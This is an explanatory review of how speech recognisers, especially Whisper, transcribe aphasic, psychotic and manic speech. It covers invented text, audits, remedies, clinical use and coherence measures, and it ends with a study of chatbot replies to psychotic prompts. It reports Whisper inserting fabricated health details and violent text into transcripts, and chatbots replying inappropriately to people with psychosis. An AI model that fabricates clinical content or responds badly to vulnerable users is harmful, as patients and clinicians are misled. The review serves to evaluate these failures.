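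The researchers ran every segment through OpenAI's paid Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. They left the randomness setting at zero, which should have produced nearly identical transcripts. Whisper's ordinary mishearings tended to stay the same, but its invented text changed. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with "Take the bread and add butter", but one continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash.

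A program picked out segments whose two machine transcripts, one from each run, differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments (1.4%). The invented text appeared in both runs for 125 segments and in only one run for the other 62.

The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, in three overlapping groups.

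| Type of harm | Share of affected transcripts | Example of added text |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | A "blood-soaked stroller", in a story about rescuing a cat |
| False names, relationships or health details | 13% | "What kind of handicap did she have?", after a man described his wife calling the doctor |
| False authority | 8% | "Thank you for watching!", in the middle of Cinderella |

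The 38% figure depends on a broad definition of harm. This definition covers "That's my daughter", which Whisper added to the cat story. That line is harmless in a fairy tale, but an invented relative or illness in a patient's record could mislead a doctor.

The 1.4% figure is probably too low. The method misses any invented text that Whisper produced identically twice, and the researchers did not count passages in foreign languages, which Whisper sometimes produced even when they had set the language to English.

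A rate per sentence also understates the risk for a whole conversation. In Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, the linguist Mark Liberman calculates that if 1% of segments contain invented text, an interview of 100 segments has a 37% chance of containing none. For speakers with aphasia, he gives 15%, using a rate of 1.9%. That rate seems to be a slip, because 0.019 is the study's p-value. The actual rate of 1.7% gives 18%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. One commenter on the post suspects that they cluster in noisy recordings, in which case more interviews would have no invented text and a few would have a lot.

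### How far pauses explain the gap

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of control segments. The rates were 1.8% and 1.2% in subsets of the two groups with similar age, sex, race and education.

Pauses are the obvious suspect. Koenecke and colleagues used software to measure how much of each segment contained no detectable voice. The average was 41% for people with aphasia and 15% for the control group. But pauses distinguish the affected segments from the others only weakly:

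| Group | Non-vocal time, segments with invented text | Non-vocal time, other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control | 16.2% | 15.4% |

The study's regression, which adjusts for other traits of the speaker and the segment, gives a similar result. Raising the non-vocal share from the control average to the aphasia average multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3. Longer sentences also raise the odds, an effect that silence would not predict.

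The best evidence that pauses are not the whole cause comes from an appendix analysis that also matched segments on speaking rate and non-vocal share. Whisper still invented text more often for people with aphasia, in about 2% of segments against 0.6% for the comparison group. (The paper prints these rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but with 2,352 segments those would mean less than one affected segment.) Only about 30 segments were affected, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Unusual word choice or unclear sounds could explain the remaining gap, but the study did not test either.

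### What later versions changed

In December 2023, the team ran the 187 affected segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from people with aphasia. Chance alone cannot explain this drop, since two-thirds of the segments had produced invented text in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute it to an update that OpenAI made in late November.

The team also reran 250 randomly chosen segments to check whether the update had introduced new invented text, and found one case. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. Sridhar and Wu also found much less invented text with a newer Whisper version, which suggests that the improvement was real.

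Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favours the competitors, because the team had chosen the segments because Whisper had failed on them, and another company's recogniser might fail on different ones.

OpenAI has since replaced Whisper in its own service. OpenAI reports that a transcription model from December 2025 invented text about 90% less often than Whisper version 2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. Those conditions are closer to a noisy phone call than to the pauses in aphasic speech. According to OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide, the company will shut down its paid Whisper service in February 2027.

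Whisper will remain in use because anyone can download and run it. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month of Whisper-large-v3 from one site. A clinic that buys a transcription product may therefore not know which version of Whisper it uses.

### The audit of six services

*Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested six services on 6,185 AphasiaBank clips. Several of the "Careless Whisper" researchers also worked on this study, but here each clip was a speaker's whole turn instead of a single sentence. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they are weak evidence of how current products perform.

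The table gives WERs for all the clips and for a matched subset of 2,448, in which the two groups were similar in age, sex, race, education, background noise and words per clip.

| Service | All clips: control | All clips: aphasia | Matched: control | Matched: aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 6% | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Google Chirp | 7% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 6% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
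| Amazon | 8% | 16% | 9% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9% | 17% | 11% | 13% |
| AssemblyAI | 8% | 17% | 9% | 14% |

All six services did worse on aphasic speech, by a statistically significant margin. Mei and colleagues describe the matched results as consistent with the full ones, but matching shrank the gap from 6–9 points to 1–5. Part of the original gap therefore came from differences other than aphasia, such as age.

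Matching may also have removed some of the effect of aphasia itself. People with severe aphasia say few words, so a clip with as many words as a control speaker's usually comes from someone with a mild form. People with the mildest type in the sample supplied 42% of the classified aphasic clips before matching and 52% after. The real gap probably lies between the gaps measured before and after matching.

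The paper mainly argues that auditors commonly make three mistakes: they clean up transcripts in only one way before scoring them, compare groups that are too broad, and rely on word error rate (WER) alone.

Cleaning turns a verbatim reference transcript into a record of what the speaker meant to say. All six people with aphasia whom the researchers asked preferred the most heavily cleaned version. The amount of cleaning can change how systems rank. Averaged over aphasic clips, Rev AI had the highest WER of the six systems (78%) when the reference kept every filler, and the lowest (20%) when fillers were removed. Further cleaning changed most scores by only one or two percentage points.

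Error rates vary more among people with aphasia than averages for broad groups show. Average WER across the services was 7% for the control group, 13% for fluent aphasia and 21% for non-fluent aphasia, in which people struggle to get words out. By specific type, it ranged from 12% for anomic aphasia, a mild form that mainly affects word-finding, to 31% for global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper ranked third of the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia, so a person with severe aphasia who relied on an overall ranking could choose the wrong product.

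Features of the recording also matter. The study's regression included background noise, clip length, the share of the clip without a voice, and the speaker's traits. Aphasia still added about 7 percentage points to the word error rate (WER), and a 10-point increase in the non-vocal share added 2.3 points.

Word error rate (WER) does not separate invented text from ordinary mistakes, so the team used several automatic scores to pick out 1,198 suspicious Whisper clips and checked them by hand. They found invented text in 56 clips, 53 from people with aphasia and 3 from controls. Spot checks of the other services found none. The Whisper counts probably exaggerate the difference between the two groups, because the team hand-checked only clips that scored badly. The scores could easily have missed one invented phrase in a long, otherwise accurate control clip.

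These 56 clips are 0.9% of the total, but this rate is not comparable with the earlier 1.4%. In 35 of the clips, the invented text was in a foreign language, a type the first study left out.

The audit also shows that default settings can greatly affect accuracy. Microsoft's standard model treated a long silence as the end of the recording and stopped transcribing, which gave it a WER of 79%. Google's default often returned nothing. The researchers switched both to better settings before the main comparison, so a customer who kept the defaults would have had far worse results than those in the table.

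### Silence, the language prior and the cut

Researchers have offered three explanations for why Whisper invents text. Silence itself may trigger the invented text, the model may rely too much on its language prior when the audio is weak, or the audio may be cut in a way that leaves a fragment for the model to complete.

The evidence that silence leads to invented text comes mainly from recordings with no speech in them. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran 301,317 such files through Whisper-large-v3, which wrote words for 40.3% of them. They then added non-speech sounds before or after 80 spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected invented text in 0.3% of the resulting transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with 10 seconds, and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Pure silence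 was nearly as harmful as other sounds.

Mei and colleagues found contrary evidence when they altered 241 AphasiaBank clips in seven ways and ran them through OpenAI's service. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not significantly increase invented text, but adding loud noise throughout or cutting the clip off before the speaker had finished did. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, and the two teams ran Whisper differently, so silence is still a likely trigger, though an unreliable one.

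The language prior better explains the content of the inventions. In tests by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the inventions. The researchers trace such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Cutting the same sound to a different length also produced different text, so the sound alone does not determine the words.

According to Zolkepli, another reason Whisper does not stop is that developers usually trim training recordings to speech, which leaves almost no examples where the correct transcript is empty. Trimming test recordings the same way hides the fault. Zolkepli searched for failures in two collections that both include YouTube audio, and Whisper failed on 54.7% of the clips from the untrimmed collection and 0.41% of those from the collection trimmed to speech.

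Whisper's tendency to invent text does not seem to come from a single component. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% by changing the activity of Whisper's encoder (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) changed the decoder instead and reduced the average rate across three Whisper sizes from 31.3% to 3.7% (*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*).

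Mei and colleagues found that AphasiaBank's time stamps were sometimes imprecise, and cutting at them could remove part of a word or phrase, so they kept whole turns together. When they deliberately cut clips short, Whisper tended to add a word or two after the cut. The earlier study, "Careless Whisper," cut recordings at sentence level, and in many of its published examples the invented text comes at the end of the segment. The cutting may therefore have caused some of those inventions.

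They would still be relevant in practice, because software that splits a recording at pauses would make similar cuts in the middle of an aphasic speaker's sentences.

### Removing silence, and what else goes with it

The most common remedy is to run a speech detector before the recogniser. Barański and colleagues compared this with other remedies, using speech surrounded by non-speech sounds.

| Remedy | Clips with detected invented text | WER |
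|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping silence | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and known stock phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero detector, then deletion | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros in the last two rows are less impressive than they look, because the researchers detected invented text by searching for loops and for phrases on their list, which are exactly what the deletion step removes. The WERs are a fairer measure, and they are lower with a good detector. But detection was easy in this test because the recordings were clear and had no long pauses where speakers searched for words.

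Speech detectors give different results on harder recordings. In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of sound monitoring in assisted living, three detectors classified 8.5%, 12.9% and 20.0% of the same home recordings as speech. Depending on the detector, deleting "silence" from such audio may also delete quiet speech. But keeping all the audio risks adding invented text, since Whisper produced words for 94.9% of the windows in which no detector found speech.

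Removing silence does not eliminate all invented text either. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* used a version of Whisper with a built-in detector for removing silence to transcribe clinical picture descriptions. The transcripts were mostly accurate but occasionally contained loops such as "the boy the boy the boy the boy", or speech that the software had found in background chatter.

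Fixes inside the recogniser involve a similar trade-off. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method rejected 0.4% to 10% of real speech clips as silence, depending on the model and test set. Those clips were audiobook readings, so losses would probably be larger on faint or halting speech. They suggest flagging doubtful passages for a person to check instead of deleting them, which would suit clinical recordings.

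Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained on non-speech audio with empty transcripts. It wrote words for 16.7% of clips of room tone, compared with 59.5% for the base model. But it also returned nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech, and people with aphasia often repeat themselves. It recovered 41% of spoken phrases, down from 68% for the base model, partly because it focuses on Malay and most of the test phrases were in other languages.

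Zolkepli's solution was to train Whisper on silent clips and synthetic recordings in which a voice says the stock phrases. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 83% of spoken phrases, up from 70%. It still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without speech.

### Reports of hospital use

In October 2024, an Associated Press story by Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann brought the issue to a wide audience. The story is on the Pulitzer Center's website as *Researchers Say an AI-Powered Transcription Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). It does not independently confirm the findings of "Careless Whisper", because Schellmann co-wrote that study and the Pulitzer Center helped fund it.

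More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using an AI scribe that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, although OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company's technology chief confirmed that the tool erased the original audio, so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

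The most alarming figures in the story are estimates from people the reporters interviewed. One researcher found invented text in eight of ten transcripts of public meetings. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Liberman criticises the story for not naming these people, which makes their methods impossible to check.

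Their figures may be consistent with the study's, because they count whole transcripts or hours rather than sentences. If 1% of sentences contained invented text and the errors were independent, about 80% of transcripts with 160 sentences would contain an invention. But none of the estimates comes from a hospital, and the story identifies no patient harmed by an invented passage. It also describes the study's recordings as clear audio without mentioning that about 40% of the clips came from people with aphasia.

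Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical recordings. Its software splits each draft note into separate facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript. The clinician then reviews the note. This check can catch content that the summariser adds, but not invented text already in the transcript. Nabla said that storing all audio would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and that clinicians could choose to keep a recording with the patient's consent.

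The company also said that users had never reported invented text as a significant problem. That is weak reassurance, because clinicians usually have no recording to check a note against.

Two days later, Nabla announced that its model had produced no invented text on the 187 "Careless Whisper" segments, after three rounds of human review. Five other companies' services had already done the same, and OpenAI's updated Whisper had invented text on only 12. The test shows that Nabla's model does not repeat Whisper's old mistakes on those segments. Measuring how often it invents text in real consultations would require new recordings of patients, including some with aphasia.

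## Machine and human transcripts compared in psychosis and mania

Psychiatrists judge thought disorder partly by how well a patient's sentences connect, so tidying those sentences in a transcript removes evidence. Several teams have checked for this by comparing machine and human transcripts of the same recordings. The machine transcripts of speech from people with schizophrenia contained many errors and scored as more coherent than the human ones. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for speech recorded during mania.

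### Higher coherence scores in schizophrenia

Pandey, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond word error rate to evaluate automatic speech recognition*, studied 50 speech samples from people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. Word error rates ranged from 31% to 58% and varied systematically with the severity of positive symptoms (such as delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech) and with the speaker's country of birth.

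Formal thought disorder usually leaves pronunciation intact, so it should not cause error rates this high by itself. However, the link with positive symptoms fits a recogniser's bias towards common word sequences. The link with country of birth suggests that accent, which is unrelated to illness, also matters. Two equally unwell patients could therefore get transcripts of very different quality, and any symptom scores calculated from those transcripts could also differ.

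The machine transcripts also had fewer sentences and higher semantic similarity than the human ones. Language measures calculated from the machine transcripts correlated less strongly with the patients' symptom scores.

Researchers often use semantic similarity as a stand-in for coherence. Pandey and colleagues measured it with GloVe, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector) based on the words that tend to occur near it. "Doctor" and "nurse" have similar vectors, while "doctor" and "gravel" do not. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

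similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A patient who starts talking about their bed, then the shop that sold it, then the shopkeeper's brother should score lower, on average, than one who keeps talking about sleep.

A recogniser can raise a transcript's coherence score by replacing an odd word with an ordinary one. For example, if a patient says that the neighbours are "reading my blood" and the recogniser writes "reading my blog", the transcript becomes more coherent but loses evidence of a possible delusion.

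Losing the breaks between sentences can also raise the score, even if every word is right. Many measures represent a sentence by the average of its word vectors, and longer sentences have more similar averages. In a simplified model, each word vector has a part that all the words share and a part that varies at random. Two sentences of n words each then have an expected similarity of about

similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + r / n)

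where r is the size of the random part relative to the shared part. If r is 5, sentences of five words have a similarity of 0.50. Merging them in pairs gives sentences of ten words and a similarity of 0.67. WER would not register this change, because researchers usually strip out punctuation before they count errors.

But a higher similarity score does not always make a patient look healthier. Although early studies linked incoherent speech to low similarity, more recent ones have often found raised similarity in psychosis. One, *Progressive changes in descriptive discourse in First Episode of Schizophrenia* (2021), found it in untreated patients. On this newer interpretation, the recogniser could make a patient seem more ill, rather than more coherent as the older one implies. The weaker correlation with symptom scores is better evidence of harm, because it means the machine transcripts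 carried less information about the illness whichever interpretation is right.

Merging sentences in a transcript also inflates sentence length. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia*, a review, describes a study by Jeong and colleagues of seven inpatients, in which those with more derailment and pressured speech used longer sentences. Merged sentences could therefore make someone look more coherent by one measure and more disorganised by another. The link between symptoms and sentence length is uncertain, though, because the study was so small.

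Pandey and colleagues consider how such errors could affect health records, voice chatbots and tools that support clinical decisions. They conclude that the type, meaning and context of an error matter as well as the error rate. For example, a clinician who sees "reading my blog" in a patient's record has no reason to ask about it.

### Why diagnosis can survive these errors

*Combining automatic speech recognition with semantic natural language processing in schizophrenia* (Ciampelli, Voppel and colleagues, 2023) used semantic similarity to distinguish people with schizophrenia from people without it. The speech recogniser had a mean word error rate of 30.4%, but diagnosis from its transcripts was nearly as accurate as diagnosis from human ones.

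| Measure | Machine transcripts | Human transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Sensitivity (patients correctly identified) | 70% | 75% |
| Specificity (healthy people correctly identified) | 86% | 86% |

The difference in performance was not statistically significant, but this does not prove the transcripts are equivalent, since five more patients in every hundred were missed with machine transcripts than with human ones.

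The results are compatible mainly because Ciampelli and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of transcript. If a recogniser adds 0.1 to everybody's similarity score, a classifier trained on its transcripts learns a cut-off that is 0.1 higher, and its accuracy does not change. A classifier trained on human transcripts would keep the old cut-off and misclassify people near it. A clinic could easily create this mismatch by buying a classifier trained on human transcripts and using it on machine ones. Updating the recogniser could have a similar effect.

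Sorting people into two groups is also easier than grading how ill they are. A recogniser could blur the difference between moderate and severe disorganisation and still leave both groups distinguishable from healthy speakers. Such blurring would weaken the link with symptom severity, which Pandey and colleagues examined.

Transcription errors also affect some language measures much more than others. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum*, a study of online assessment, compared 25 measures calculated from machine and human transcripts in two sets of recordings.

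| Type of measure | Correlation between machine and human transcripts |
|---|---|
| Syntax (sentence structure) | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Speech connectivity (how words link up in sequence) | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Semantic coherence | 0.38 to 0.99 |

In the recordings with better transcripts, 24 of the 25 measures had a correlation above 0.7 between machine and human transcripts, and 19 exceeded that level in both sets of recordings. The weakest correlations were for measures that depend on punctuation, including coherence, words per sentence and tangentiality (drifting away from the question). A classifier can perform well without these measures, but a psychiatrist needs them to judge whether a patient's thinking has become more disorganised this month.

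Memory tests tolerate even more transcription errors. In one test, people with serious mental illness and healthy volunteers retold a short story into an app. Language Log's *Using automatic speech-to-text in clinical applications* reports that the recogniser's overall WER was 23.3%, with fewer errors for the healthy participants. Yet memory scores calculated from the machine transcripts had a correlation of 0.99 with those from human transcripts. The scoring software only has to recognise how much of a known story the person retold, whereas a psychiatric interview has no known text to compare against.

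Ciampelli and colleagues' description of their approach as a robust and efficient method for diagnosing schizophrenia is too strong, even when the approach uses human transcripts. In a clinic where one person in ten has schizophrenia, 100 of every 1,000 people tested would have it. The approach would correctly identify 70 of them from machine transcripts and 75 from human transcripts. With either kind of transcript, it would also wrongly flag 126 people who don't have schizophrenia.

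The transcription errors in this study were most common in pronouns and the last words of sentences. Pronouns show who did what to whom, so "he hit her" and "she hit him" call for very different responses from a clinician. Vague use of "he" or "it" can also be a sign of thought disorder, and a wrong pronoun in the transcript could hide that sign or make it appear when it wasn't there.

### Therapy sessions and psychiatric consultations

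Most tests in ordinary mental-health settings report lower error rates than Pandey and colleagues found, but those tests include few people with acute psychosis or mania.

Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020) carried out the best-known early test in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*. They ran 100 therapy sessions, recorded at American college counselling services from 2013 to 2016, through Google's recogniser. The average word error rate was 25% and was almost the same for patients and therapists. The rate for individual sessions ranged from 8% to 74%.

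Clinicians read 20 of the sessions and marked 97 sentences about harm to oneself or others. The average WER for these sentences was 34%, but the median was 16%, so the recogniser transcribed most of them fairly well and a minority very badly. The difference in WER between these and other sentences fell just short of statistical significance. The recogniser also missed about one in five uses of words linked to depression, such as "hopeless" and "tired".

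Some mistakes were obvious, as when "hurt yourself" became "dirt yourself" in a therapist's question about self-harm plans. Others were harder to spot. "I'm going to try to appeal the schools" became "I'm going to try to kill the schools", which could alarm anyone searching the transcripts for threats. Miner and colleagues concluded that the technology might suit research and training but was not ready for monitoring individuals' safety.

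*Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services* (Seyedi, 2023) compared three speech recognisers and a paid human service on video interviews with 65 people. The best commercial service came close to human accuracy.

| Service | Median WER, all | Median WER, controls | Median WER, people with a mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev (human transcribers) | 7.6% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
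| Amazon Transcribe | 8.9% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Whisper | 14.8% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Zoom with Otter AI | 19.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |

None of the services did significantly worse for people with a mental health condition. But 35 of those 47 people had depression as their main diagnosis, and only nine had a psychotic or manic disorder, so an average for the whole group could easily hide a serious problem for those nine.

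Amazon's score may also be too favorable. The research team made its reference transcripts by correcting drafts from Amazon and Zoom, so any Amazon mistake the correctors missed counted as correct. The team also cut silences longer than a second from the audio for Amazon and Whisper, which lowered their error rates. A hospital that sends in raw recordings may get worse results.

The newest of these tests comes closest to real psychiatric practice. Hwang, Jordan and colleagues, in *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context* (2025), ran two versions of Whisper on consultations between a French psychiatrist and 59 patients being assessed for risk of psychosis. The consultations averaged 49 minutes. Assistants had transcribed them verbatim, keeping hesitations, mispronunciations and invented words.

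| Text used for the comparison | Mean WER |
|---|---|
| Words as transcribed, without special characters | 38% |
| Punctuation, capitals and common variants standardised | 25% |
| Stop words, single letters and 11 frequently missed words removed as well | 17% |

Stop words are very common words, such as "the", that carry little meaning alone. Hwang and colleagues attribute the last improvement mainly to fillers such as "euh", which Whisper tends to leave out. They warn that fillers can help a clinician judge a patient's mental state.

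The list of 11 words also includes "oui", "ok" and "non". In a psychiatric interview, "non" may be the whole answer to a question about hearing voices or planning suicide. The 17% therefore measures how well Whisper captures longer content words, and using it as the error rate for a consultation would be unsafe.

Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in WER between patients at risk of psychosis (mean 24% on the standardised text), patients judged not at risk (27%) and patients in a first psychotic episode (27%). The last group had only seven people, and their results varied widely. The transcripts also combined the psychiatrist's words with the patient's, so accurate transcription of a fluent psychiatrist could hide errors in transcribing a disorganised patient.

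The human transcript is not always a suitable reference either. In *Automated speech-fluency explanations for schizophrenia diagnosis*, Rajher, Marinković and colleagues (2025) recorded 58 people with schizophrenia and 68 healthy people naming as many words as they could from a category or with a given first letter. As is normal for this test, the examiners had written down only valid answers, leaving out fillers, comments and questions. The team therefore had no complete human transcript to check how well its software filtered out that material.

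A trial of relapse monitoring in psychosis, due to end in January 2029, will measure transcript quality. DecenTrialz's *Speech-based Assessment of Relapse Risk in People With Psychosis* lists six languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Czech and Turkish. According to Syfrah (2026), one of the trial's five primary outcomes is the share of users whose recordings produce high-quality transcripts, which the researchers will judge by the WER between the machine's text and a human-corrected version. Correcting a draft carries the same risk as in Seyedi's study, and WER will probably miss lost sentence breaks. But the results should show how often transcription fails for individual patients, which average error rates do not show.

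### Deleted speech and the syllable count

Psychiatrists also consider how much a patient says, since both very sparse and nonstop speech can be symptoms. A recogniser that skips words distorts this evidence, and the remaining text may look normal.

In *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* (2022), Diaz-Asper, Holmlund and colleagues measured how much information was missing from transcripts of two sets of recordings and tested a way to detect it. In one set, 91 older people talked about their memories and hobbies by phone from home. In the other, 25 patients and 79 healthy people used the story-retelling app. Google's recogniser transcribed both sets.

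| Measure | Phone calls, older people | App, patients | App, healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words, human transcript | 337 | 45 | 61 |
| Average words, machine transcript | 180 | 39 | 60 |
| WER | 63% | 45% | 17% |
| WER from omitted words | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| WER from substituted words | 15% | 24% | 11% |
| Correlation between missing syllables and WER | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The phone transcripts were missing nearly half the words. The callers were not psychiatric patients, but a clinician who read only the machine transcript of such a call might conclude that the person had little to say.

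The check works without a human transcript. A program finds syllables in the audio by looking for peaks of loudness in voiced sound. Another program counts the syllables in the machine's text, and the two counts give an estimate of what is missing:

missing share = 1 − (syllables in the transcript / syllables counted in the audio)

On the phone calls, the share of missing syllables tracked the WER closely, so it could identify bad transcripts automatically. On the app recordings, it worked only moderately well for patients and not at all for healthy people. Most errors in the app recordings were substitutions, which barely change the number of syllables. The check would therefore miss "blog" transcribed for "blood", and invented text could hide an omission by replacing the missing syllables.

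The syllable counter is also imprecise. On the phone calls, it counted an average of 597 syllables where the human transcripts had 453, so even a perfect transcript would seem to be missing about 24% of the speech. On the app recordings of healthy speakers, it slightly undercounted. A clinic would need to set its warning level using recordings from its own phones or microphones.

Diaz-Asper and colleagues excluded 22 recordings, 15 of them because the person had said fewer than ten words. In an answer that short, losing one word greatly changes the share of words missing. The check is therefore weakest for patients who say very little, for whom each lost word matters most to a clinician.

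### The timing of speech in mania

Researchers have measured the timing of manic speech more carefully than how well software transcribes it. In *Temporal Elements of Speech in Mania*, Joyce, Ayala and colleagues followed 18 adults admitted to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota with mania. They recorded each person several times, from soon after admission until discharge or a few weeks later, and rated symptoms on the Young Mania Rating Scale, counting scores of 20 or more as mania and 8 or less as remission. Patients read a passage aloud, answered open questions and described a picture, while the interviewers followed a script and did not interrupt.

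| Median per recording | Mania (17 recordings) | Remission (17 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking time | 429 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Gap between speakers' turns | 0.63 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| Syllables per second of speech | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Pauses per minute | 4.06 | 3.06 |

Patients spoke about four times as long in mania as in remission, and the gap between turns was a fifth of a second shorter. They spoke only about 3% faster, which is less than the normal variation between recordings. After adjusting for other features, however, Joyce and colleagues found that more severe mania was associated with faster speech and a less regular rhythm.

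Longer speaking time means more transcription errors even if the error rate stays the same. At the ratio of syllables to words in the phone calls, 429 seconds of speech in the manic interview comes to roughly 950 words, compared with 235 words in remission. A WER of 25% would mean about 240 errors in the manic interview and 60 in the remission interview, and a busy clinician is less likely to catch them all in the longer text.

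Manic patients paused slightly more often than patients in remission, although pressured speech is usually described as having few pauses. Pause rate had no significant link with severity. Joyce and colleagues counted any silence longer than 0.2 seconds as a pause and did not report how long the pauses lasted. If many lasted more than half a second, a voice agent may repeatedly interrupt a patient who has more to say, whereas the usual description would suggest that it waits too long.

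The study probably underrepresents the most extreme pressured speech. The median score in the manic recordings was 22, barely above the cut-off. Nine otherwise eligible patients could not take part because they had been admitted involuntarily, and the team excluded people who were aggressive or had paranoid delusions about electronic surveillance. Joyce and colleagues also suspect that patients rarely talked over the interviewer because the interviews were scripted.

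### What evidence on fast speech can fill in

No published study appears to report a word error rate for speech recorded during mania. *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies published by February 2026. Twenty-four analysed features of the sound, such as pitch, which need no transcript. The other 19 analysed words and meaning, and manual coding was more common among them, so researchers in neither group had much reason to test a speech recogniser.

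Some teams have automated the whole process. Niu, Romana and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Mismatch between Textual and Acoustic Emotion Expressions for Mood Identification*, automatically transcribed recordings of people with bipolar disorder as one step in identifying their mood. Matton, McInnis and Mower Provost, in *Into the Wild*, studied whether mood recognition carries over from clinical interviews to personal conversations. Both teams aimed to recognise mood, not to measure how well software transcribes manic speech.

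Recordings are also scarce. *The Role of Selected Speech Signal Characteristics* identifies only one available collection of manic speech, with 218 samples from 46 patients and 49 healthy people. The healthy speakers also acted out mania and depression, and a recogniser's score on acted mania would be weak evidence about the real condition.

Tests of fast speech in healthy people can show how well a recogniser handles shortened sounds and blurred word boundaries. The tests on Indian languages found no consistent effect of speed. Judging by the Mayo figures, speed may matter less than the name "pressured speech" implies, at least in moderate mania.

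Fast speech from healthy people is a poor substitute for manic speech when testing a recogniser, because mania changes speech in other ways too. Zaher and colleagues say these include derailment, grammatical errors and repeated words. They also describe a study of 51 people by Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues, in which more severe mania was associated with louder, faster speech in men but quieter, lower-pitched and less clear speech in women. Testing a recogniser only on fast, loud voices could therefore miss a problem that mainly affects women.

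The schizophrenia studies may be a better guide to some of these problems. The review *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* cites a study in which formal thought disorder was more common in first-episode mania (45%) than in first-episode schizophrenia (19%). If recognisers replace unusual phrases with ordinary ones when transcribing people with schizophrenia, they probably do the same with people in mania, however fast they speak.

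A direct test could use the 5.6 hours of clear headset recordings that Joyce and colleagues already have, many of them from the same people in mania and in remission. At the $1.50 a minute that Seyedi gives for commercial human transcription, reference transcripts for all the recordings would cost about $500.

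## How models interpret disordered speech once it is transcribed

A language model can misjudge what a speaker means, how urgent the message is or what state the speaker is in, even when the speech recogniser got every word right. Chatbots from 2025 replied badly to typed psychotic statements much more often than to ordinary ones, while the best models from 2026 handle delusions far better. Few tests have used language that is itself disorganised. Voice systems often identify a slurred or confused voice but respond only to the words.

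### Chatbot replies to psychotic prompts

The main controlled test is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type to ChatGPT, and paired each with a control statement of similar length, structure and content but no psychotic elements. The statements covered delusions, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication. In August 2025, the team entered every statement once into each of three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it.

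| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio for a worse rating, psychotic against control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid default at the time) | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o (previous paid default) | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |

A second analysis modelled all three versions together and gave odds ratios of 26 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto. News reports described the free version's result as "26 times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 5% of control replies fell short, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that 58% of replies to psychotic prompts did, about 12 times the rate.

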